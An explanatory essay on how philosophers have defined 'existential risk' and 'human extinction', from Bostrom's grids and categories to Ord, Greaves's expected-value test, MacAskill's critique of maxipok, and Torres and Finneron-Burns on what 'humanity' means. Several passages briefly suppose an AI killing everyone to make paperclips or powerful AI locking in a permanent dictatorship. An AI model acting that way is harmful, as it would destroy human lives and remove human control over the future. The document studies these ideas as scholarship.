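# The meanings of "existential risk" and "extinction"

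## How Nick Bostrom defined existential risk, 2002 to 2013

An existential risk is a risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The term comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and has since spread from academic philosophy to public debate about artificial intelligence. Bostrom's definition includes catastrophes that humanity would survive, but many people now take the term to mean only extinction.

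Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. It applies to a virus that would kill every human being, but also to a global dictatorship under which humanity would survive, but which would use surveillance to make revolt impossible and rule for as long as people existed. In both cases, people would lose the long and possibly very good future they might have had.

### The 2002 definition and its grid

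Bostrom called a risk existential if it threatened to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition is unusual, and it is easiest to understand alongside the grid he used to classify risks of every size.

Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk threatens: a single person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each of them, and it is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. His example of a global, endurable risk is the thinning of the ozone layer. He marked the global, terminal box with an X, and the risks in that box are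 existential risks.

Bostrom called an outcome "terminal" if it either annihilates its victims or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for one person were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. A terminal outcome need not be deadly, since someone serving a life sentence may be in perfect health and still lose most of what their life could have been. A dictatorship that never ends would do the same to the whole of humanity. Bostrom was still using this comparison in his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013).

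A risk is endurable rather than terminal if the victims can recover from it, however much they suffer. Bostrom classed both a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such a regime could well be terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

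Bostrom's use of "risk" depends on what people know at the time, so calling something an existential risk does not imply that it could really end the world. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, because nobody at the time could rule the disaster out, and people have to act on the probabilities they have.

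### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, alluding to T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

In a bang, intelligent life that originated on Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. A terrorist could cause one by releasing an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality.

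In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", by which Bostrom meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities than ours. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, and the survivors could never rebuild it.

A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples begins with an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to improve itself further, and eventually becomes powerful enough to arrange the world around its own preferences.

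In a whimper, which takes longer, a posthuman civilisation arises, and then competition among its members favours those who waste nothing on unproductive "hobbies", until the things people now value have almost disappeared. Bostrom thought consciousness might be one of the things lost.

Of the four categories, only the bang is extinction by definition. Bostrom defined the others by what happens to the posthuman future: humanity misses it, gets a poor version of it, or lets it decay. Critics object that this makes one particular ideal part of the definition of disaster. One odd result is that his list of crunches includes "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity simply proves too difficult. Nobody need die early, and there may be no moment at which anything goes wrong. Bostrom accepted that, on his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be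 an existential disaster.

The permanent dictatorship can fall into two categories in this scheme. It is a crunch if the regime freezes technology, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a shriek if the regime reaches the posthuman stage but then permits only a small part of the good such a world could hold. Identifying a shriek requires knowing what is desirable. Bostrom recognized that different answers could greatly change the classification, but he did not settle the question. If a desirable future must include most of the people alive today, for example, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

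### Global catastrophic risk, 2008

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic later edited a book about a broader class of disasters, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They conceded that the term has no sharp definition, and used it loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They counted an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if it spares some part of the world, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

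The main difference between global catastrophic risk and existential risk is that a global catastrophe counts as one whether or not humanity recovers. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, but global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic listed the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars, among others.

| Category | A case inside it | A case outside it |
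|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A virus kills every human being | A world dictatorship that never ends |
| Existential catastrophe | A world dictatorship that never ends | A Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years |
| Global catastrophe | An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people | An earthquake that kills 10,000 people |

Bostrom and Cirkovic treated existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. This is right for viruses and tyrants, but less obviously so for technological arrest, where life might never get worse than it is today. Arrest counts as damage only if failing to improve does. The editors seem to have thought so, since they measured the loss in quality of life against what would otherwise have been possible.

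They also redrew the grid, adding a column for "imperceptible" harms and a row for "trans-generational" ones, which affect everyone alive now and everyone who could exist in the future. In *A New Typology of Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2015) suspects that ageing prompted the extra row. Ageing kills people everywhere, so on the 2002 grid it seems both global and terminal, which would put it in the box marked X, for existential risks. Yet it does not threaten humanity, because new generations replace those that die. The new row keeps ageing out of the existential box. Torres also objects that people survive some of the outcomes labelled "terminal".

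### The 2013 revision

Bostrom had already dropped the word "terminal" by the time Torres wrote. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) renamed the worst column of the grid "crushing" and added a new top row, "pan-generational", for harms to all or almost all future generations. It also redefined an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ...".

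Adding the word "premature" brought the definition into line with what Bostrom meant. Read literally, the 2002 definition made any end of intelligent life an existential disaster, even one trillions of years away when the universe runs out of usable energy. Bostrom said at the time that he did not want to count that case, which might be the best ending available. In 2013 he went further and called such endings "existential successes", provided that humanity has first realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

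The word "desirable" similarly limits the second half of the definition, because potential can be for good or bad. A civilisation that permanently lost the ability to build torture chambers on other planets would have lost some potential, but nobody would regret the loss.

Bostrom renamed the four classes and changed some of their boundaries. He now defined them using "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

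- **Human extinction** means that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never reaches it. Civilisation may collapse and not recover, level off far below the maximum, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- **Flawed realisation** means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right afterwards. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines replace biological minds and build a rich, capable civilisation, but the machines are not conscious, so there is nobody there to enjoy it.
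- **Subsequent ruination** means that humanity reaches maturity in good order and something later wrecks its prospects, such as a hostile civilisation from elsewhere.

Some of the changes tidy the classification. In 2002, a slow decline in fertility that ended the human species did not fit any category well, because bangs were sudden, crunches left humans alive, and whimpers happened only after humanity had reached maturity. The later classification counts it as extinction. It also splits the whimpers into two categories, according to whether the flaw was already present when humanity reached maturity or came from something that happened later.

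The move from posthumanity to technological maturity matters more. The new standard is what a civilisation can do, rather than what kind of beings live in it. The two standards are closer than they seem, though, because Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to enhance human biology, settle space and build artificial minds. He observed that most discussion so far had dealt only with extinction, and he wanted the new scheme to draw attention to the other three classes.

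Bostrom also clarified which categories depend on value judgements. Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, because both mean that humanity did not reach maturity. Calling a future flawed or ruined requires judging how good it is. In 2002 he had written that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he reversed this position and counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would judge fairly benign.

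Extinction in the everyday sense is still not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth, of any species. If human beings evolved into something else, or machines replaced them, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on how the successors lived.

### What the broad category was for

Bostrom's justification for putting extinction and stagnation in the same category is practical. In both papers he used the category to state a rule of thumb for people who want to help humankind as a whole. The rule, which he called "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

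The reasoning starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quoted at length. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all later history. Bostrom roughly estimated how many lives that history could contain. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives on average. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person would otherwise have existed. Many philosophers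 reject at least one of these assumptions.

The argument, however, also applies to outcomes that humanity survives. If the loss of the future is what makes extinction so bad, then a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all the value of that future is bad for the same reason and on much the same scale. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raise the chance of permanent dictatorship by three (the figures are invented). Someone who cared only about survival would build it, but under maxipok it should not be built, because it lowers the chance of an OK outcome by one point. Bostrom had this sort of trade-off in mind when he warned that global monitoring strong enough to suppress every dangerous discovery would, without adequate safeguards, create a serious existential risk of its own.

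Bostrom did not offer maxipok as an absolute principle, since there are moral ends besides avoiding catastrophe. He also distinguished it from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst outcome of every action includes existential catastrophe, and maximin implies that people should enjoy the present rather than try to reduce the risk. Maxipok is itself crude, because it sorts all futures into two categories and ignores the differences within each, although Bostrom granted that one existential catastrophe can be much worse than another. He also never fixed how much potential a future must lose to count as a catastrophe, which leaves the rule as imprecise as the word "potential".

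Even Bostrom's own work sometimes treats extinction as if it were the whole category. In 2013 he reported that people who had looked into the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. The two figures in the accompanying footnote are both for extinction. One is the median answer, 19 per cent, from an informal poll, mostly of academic experts. The other comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. Neither figure includes the chance of a permanent dictatorship. On Bostrom's definition, the total should be the chance of premature extinction plus the chance of the other three classes.

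## Attempts to make the definition precise, 2015 to 2026

Bostrom's definition depends on the words "permanent" and "potential", which are less clear than they look. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord illustrated the problem with two stories about a world dictatorship. Both were then at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed.

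### A slight chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord discussed a scenario in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. After the regime has lasted thousands of years, ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades, and everyone dies. If "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that this placed the catastrophe thousands of years too late, because the regime had already done most of the damage and something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's definition handles this case well, because humanity permanently lost its potential when the regime took over.

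The other story is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and it is unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If it does not, the concept leaves out just the sort of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. If it does, and humanity then recovers, the loss will not have been permanent, which the definition requires it to be.

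Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. A regime that will probably last forever destroys most of it on the day it takes power, even if humanity later escapes. An escape would make expected value jump back up. They called such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth may have been an example. They called the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope".

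The expected-value definition also makes better sense of technological arrest, where the step to posthumanity proves too hard. Bostrom had to count that as a disaster. Under the new definition, failing to reach a future that was always unlikely means losing little expected value, unless that future would be so good that it accounts for most of the expected value despite being unlikely.

Even so, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever that term will do. People readily understand it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon, and the competing definitions usually cover the same events. The researcher Michael Aird repeated the advice in his 2020 post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, after finding that people often wrote "existential risk" when they meant only extinction.

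### Ord's three forms and his one in six

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020), the book that brought the subject to a wider public, defined existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", returning to the idea of potential rather than using the expected-value definition. This definition need not mention extinction separately, since extinction is one way of destroying potential. A new dark age, however terrible, does not qualify if humanity could recover from it.

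Ord sorted existential catastrophes by the kind of world they leave behind. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves people but no civilisation, for instance because the disaster has damaged the environment too badly for anyone to rebuild. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

A dystopia can exist without a tyrant, and the people in it might even be happy with it. One of Ord's examples, which Aird quotes in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, is a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion. Aird points out that such a "desired dystopia" could arrive with no deaths and no economic damage. It would then be an existential catastrophe but not a global catastrophe as Bostrom and Cirkovic described one. Ord would even count a decision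 to give up all further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential is much greater than what it has achieved so far. He compared it to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the child may lose a great deal.

Ord used "potential" to mean the set of all futures that remain open to humanity, including those that need technology nobody has invented. He deliberately did not say how to measure how much potential that set represents. This lets people who disagree about ethics use the same definition. They can agree that losing nearly everything worth having would be a catastrophe without first agreeing on what is worth having. In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord gave five moral reasons to care about such a loss, including duties to past generations and the possibility that humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe.

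He also left the threshold vague, though he gave some guidance. Very little of humanity's potential can remain, but an event can qualify even if there is a remote chance of recovery. A regime with a slight chance of escape can therefore still qualify, but only by stipulation.

Ord's best-known estimate is that the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century is about one in six. This includes all three forms of catastrophe, so the chance of extinction alone can be no higher and is presumably lower. The estimate dates a catastrophe from when it becomes inevitable, so if climate change in the next hundred years made collapse inevitable, it would count even if the collapse came centuries later.

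In the talk, Ord roughly broke down the figure. The fossil record suggests that all natural risks together come to no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century. He judged the risk from existing human causes to be about 30 times larger, and the risk from emerging technology about 50 times larger again. Most of the total came from his beliefs about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and dangers nobody has thought of yet. He did not expect every reader to arrive at the same numbers. In a passage of the book quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he cautions that they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

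Readers can easily mistake this for an estimate of extinction, and Ord's own phrasing has sometimes added to the confusion. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he said there was about a one in six chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years", which most people would take to mean that everyone dies.

### Greaves: lost in fact, or lost in expectation

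Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, took up the questions Ord had left open. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a working paper that the journal *The Monist* published the following year, she compared the possible definitions one by one.

She began with extinction as the definition. Even with the added conditions that it must be premature and must end all intelligent, sentient life that came from Earth, she found it too narrow, because other outcomes could be about as bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner. Some people also doubt that extinction would be bad at all, for example because of what humans do to other animals, but would still want a term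 that covers a permanent world tyranny.

Greaves's own approach is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This leaves open whether "bad" refers to how things actually turn out or to how they could reasonably be expected to turn out.

If an existential catastrophe is defined by how things actually turn out, nobody living under a new world dictatorship can be sure that its takeover was one, since the regime might still fall. Helping a stranger across the road could also count as an existential catastrophe, if the small delay changed which children were later born and one of them grew up to found a permanent tyranny. Greaves pointed out that requiring a catastrophe to be bad in itself, and not just lead to something bad, would rule out the central cases too, because most of the harm of extinction or permanent tyranny also lies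 in the long future that follows. She thought a definition based on actual outcomes was reasonable, but preferred one based on expected value.

Her test compares two losses. One is the expected value that the event removes, and the other is the expected value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if its loss is more than a large fraction of the loss from extinction. In symbols:

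E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately goes extinct. α is the large fraction. Greaves suggested 90 per cent for α, but thought 50 per cent would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague.

The test is easiest to see in a case she called "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a world regime will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 2, and extinction 0, and that a free future was certain before the takeover. The takeover leaves a 99 per cent chance of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of 100, so the expected value falls from 100 to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

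| Situation | Best future still possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 100 |
| After the takeover | 100 | 2.98 |
| After extinction | 0 | 0 |

The takeover removes 97.02 of the 100 points that extinction would remove, so it passes the test at either threshold. But the best future still possible has not changed. If "potential" meant the value of that future, which is one of the readings Ord had mentioned, the takeover would not reduce humanity's potential and so would not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves concluded that this reading must be wrong. She added that, strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was, so on this reading perhaps nothing would ever reduce humanity's potential.

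Ord had mentioned another reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves thought this reading also failed, because it assumes ideal behaviour. People fear a permanent dictatorship largely because they do not expect humanity to act as well as it could, and this measure leaves that out. She argued that potential has to mean expected value for the definition to work, and that it is less confusing to use the term "expected value" instead.

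Whether an event qualifies can depend on the threshold chosen. If the chance of overthrowing the regime were 10 per cent, expected value after the takeover would be 11.8. The loss of 88.2 points would meet a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90 per cent.

Because the threshold is a fraction of expected value, a loss of one point can be an existential catastrophe in a world that is already ruined, even though a loss of 40 points in a free world is not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that if the hope of escape later disappeared, that would be another existential catastrophe, because it would remove most of the remaining expected value. On the figures above it would not qualify, since the drop from 2.98 to 2 is only about a third. But if life under the regime were worth 0.5 instead of 2, the drop would be from about 1.5 to 0.5, or two-thirds, and would qualify at the lower threshold.

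### Whose probabilities?

An expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves used a case called "secret lock-in" to ask which probabilities a definition should use. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance that they reasonably hope will succeed. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove. One day everybody finds out, and the question is whether that discovery was an existential catastrophe.

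Greaves's intuition was that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, and that the discovery was only bad news about it. The obvious way to calculate expected value, which is to update on new information by conditioning, gives the opposite answer. If the evidence had suggested an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing the regime, then with the same values as before, the future would have been worth 80.4 in expectation before people learned the truth and 2 afterwards. The discovery would therefore look like one of the worst events in history.

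Greaves therefore used a different operation, "counterfactual imaging", which counts only what an event would cause. Because finding out about the lock-in does not cause it, imaging keeps the chance that the regime is permanent at 20 per cent even if the evidence comes to light. (In the other 80 per cent of cases, the evidence would be misleading.) Expected value stays at 80.4, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

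The takeover itself is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how much of the hidden truth goes into the description of the event. Described as "a dictatorship takes over", it lowers expected value only from 100 to 80.4, far too little to qualify, because the evidence at the time suggests that people will probably overthrow it. It easily qualifies if the description is "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes over", which lowers expected value to 2.

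One way round this is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows. Once the regime had its technology, the objective chance of removing it was close to zero, so the takeover was a catastrophe however it is described. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities. Greaves leaned towards probabilities based on evidence, because it is unclear which science should supply the objective ones. A chemist and a political scientist, for example, may see the chance of a revolution quite differently. But for this case, objective chances seem to give the simpler answer.

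She also put the word "permanent" back into her preferred definition. Her reason was an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life goes back to normal. The harm could be as great as that of extinction, but it would be over by 2200, whereas the dangers people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future. "Permanent" has to mean something like an expected loss spread over all later times, or it would bring back the puzzle about a regime that might fall.

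A more basic limit is that the test works only if extinction would be very bad. If extinction would be no loss, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledged that people who hold this view would need a different benchmark, but did not propose one. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object more broadly that definitions based on lost value depend on ethical assumptions that most people do not share.

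Greaves also conceded that the word "existential" fits the broad concept poorly, since many of the cases are not obviously about whether anything exists. She wrote that one would ideally choose a different term. One could reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake, but she kept the word for continuity with what others had written.

### Do futures divide neatly into success and catastrophe?

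Under each of these definitions, an event either qualifies or doesn't. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, have argued that this two-way division leaves out much of what matters. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, distinguished two ways to improve the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity does survive.

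William MacAskill, a philosopher, illustrated the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible, with the chance of survival still at 80 per cent, would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. These figures measure the size of each problem, not how easy it is to solve. MacAskill thought the strongest argument against his view was that progress on flourishing may be much harder, so he claimed only that the two were of roughly similar priority.

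Part of this disagreement with Bostrom is about words. MacAskill used "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value. But a future stuck forever at 10 per cent of the best feasible value would fall far short of its potential, and in 2013 Bostrom would have called that "flawed realisation", one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. On the expected-value test, the same future is not a catastrophe, because with MacAskill's numbers the expected value today is only 8 per cent of the best feasible value, so 10 per cent would be a slight improvement. Much of the work on flourishing therefore counts as reducing existential risk if loss is measured from the best possible future, but not if it is measured from what people can now expect.

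Some of the disagreement remains however one defines the terms. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article by MacAskill and Assadi, argues against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

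MacAskill and Assadi say that maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce one in between. Bostrom himself had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

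Bostrom suggested that futures might divide in this way because any civilisation that is good enough will gradually find its way to the best path, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Another possibility is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But suffering does not seem to be limited in the same way, so bad futures could still vary widely. A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but argue that even then different groups could control different parts of space. If half of them used their resources in the best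 way, the future would have about half of its possible value.

The authors also reject the idea that the effects of every change short of extinction eventually fade. They think lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies for changes. Even if the effects of most changes did fade, those of permanent dictatorships would fade too, so this would support simply maximising the chance that civilisation survives rather than maxipok.

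They propose widening the focus to "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is far lower than the 50 or 90 per cent in Greaves's test, and it includes questions such as what legal rights digital minds should have and who can own what in space.

Bostrom has a good defence against part of this. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so an example in which it gives the wrong answer does not refute it. The article turns it into a stricter principle about which actions are best in the highest-stakes decisions, and that principle depends on an equally strict form of Dichotomy. A looser form may be enough to support a rule of thumb. Perhaps most permanent changes that could make the future worse would destroy more than nine-tenths of its value. If so, people who try to avoid existential catastrophe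 will usually be working on the right problems, despite exceptions like the world government. Maxipok may also be easier for people to follow together. The United States and China could agree not to end the world without agreeing on which values or institutions should shape its future, as they would have to if they were deciding what to lock in.

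## Whose extinction, and whose idea of a good future

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended "extinction risk" as the plainer term, and in most conversations it is. But philosophers disagree about who would have to die out for "human extinction" to have happened, and some think humanity could continue after the last human being has died. They also disagree about whether it matters what comes after extinction.

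### Terminal, final and normative extinction

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes at least six senses in which humanity could go extinct, three of which matter here. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, as the dodo did. Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

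Suppose people have fewer and fewer children over the next three hundred years, while digital minds gradually take over running the world. There is no violence, and the last human being dies of old age. This is terminal extinction, because *Homo sapiens* is gone, but not final extinction, because the digital minds remain. Whether it is normative extinction depends on what they are like and on who is judging. If they enjoy music, make friends and wonder about the stars, people who care mainly about conscious experience will say that nothing essential is missing. If they behave the same way but feel nothing, the same people may say that the future is worth no more than an empty planet. Anyone who thinks our successors ought to be biological will call both versions normative extinction.

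In a stock example of quicker replacement, an AI kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Torres counts this as terminal and normative extinction but not as final extinction, because the AI is a successor. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres argued that Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" leads to a similar puzzle. The AI is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading humanity would survive even though every human had been killed.

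Bostrom cannot have meant that, because his examples of bangs, the sudden extinctions, include an unfriendly AI, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* notes. Even if he had, the paperclip case would be an existential catastrophe because the machine would destroy humanity's potential, but it would be odd if the most familiar story about AI killing everyone qualified only for that reason.

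Greaves and MacAskill use a narrower definition of human extinction, which Torres also discusses. They count as human both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. If a machine that feels nothing killed everyone, humans would be extinct, because the machine would presumably lack that moral status. A conscious AI might have it, and if the AI also counted as a descendant, it could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction.

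People who agree on what extinction is may still disagree about why it would be bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct that follows. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On "further-loss views", it is also bad because of everything that would then never exist, such as future people, art and science.

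Nobody dies early in the slow replacement, so on an equivalence view nothing is wrong with it if people chose it freely and nobody suffered. On a further-loss view, it also matters whether the digital minds carry on what humans valued. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but also objects to replacing our species with digital beings. These positions are easy to combine if the real transition would hurt or coerce people, but harder if it would be slow and voluntary. In that case, Torres could still object by relying on the further-loss views, for which Torres also has some sympathy.

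### What "humanity" could mean

Much of this depends on the word "human" rather than the word "extinction". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the dictionary meaning, on which humanity is all living human beings and ends when the last of them dies. She then tests it on three cases that *Homo sapiens* survives:

- In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population.
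- In "The Stupid Virus", a disease destroys everyone's ability to reason.
- In "Hell on Earth", every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would find much comfort in any of these three cases. If she is right, they care about more than the survival of the species. Perhaps "humanity" means what humans can do and enjoy, including reason, science, art, friendship and flourishing. In that sense, humanity ends in all three cases. But it would continue if people uploaded their minds to machines and then died out, or if conscious AI replaced them, as long as the machines kept making discoveries and enjoying their lives.

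She prefers to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so that both the species and its way of life have to survive.

| Scenario | All living humans | Human abilities and flourishing | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Humanity survives | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
| The Stupid Virus | Humanity survives | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
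| Hell on Earth | Humanity survives | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |
| Thriving machines replace humans | Humanity ends | Humanity survives | Humanity ends |

Finneron-Burns acknowledges that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's answer that it may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots write the symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This explains why humans would want humans to continue, but it doesn't show that a world of thriving machines would be worse for anyone in it. The machines might also feel the same kinship with each other.

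If we leave bodies out and count only abilities and flourishing, it is also hard to see why people should try to delay their replacement by machines that would have more of both. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

Making flourishing part of the definition is more doubtful. It would imply that if a world tyranny made everyone wretched for a thousand years and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. Finneron-Burns mentions another possibility, that flourishing makes humanity valuable but isn't part of what humanity is. Humanity would then survive in Hell on Earth, but without what made its survival worthwhile. Bostrom and Ord would describe this world in much the same way, as an existential catastrophe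 without extinction.

### Separating the ethics from the study of catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp think researchers should keep such questions of value out of the study of catastrophe as far as possible. They published the first version of their paper in 2021, when Cremer worked at the institute Bostrom directed and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, which sees value in becoming posthuman, with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which puts effects on the far future first in some decisions. They argue that Bostrom's definition depends on this combination and that few people accept it. His definition counts both a nuclear war that kills everyone next year and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without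 major technological progress as existential catastrophes, though most people would not put these two futures in the same category.

The evidence that the approach is unpopular is mostly indirect. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only a small part of that group. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry that a small and unusual group is advising on which dangers everybody else should accept.

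They propose splitting the subject into four fields. "Extinction ethics" would ask whether and why human extinction is bad, and "existential ethics" would ask what kinds of society are good or bad, now and in the far future. The study of catastrophic risks would look at what causes global disasters and how likely they are. The study of extinction risks would do the same for the end of the human species, to which global disasters may contribute.

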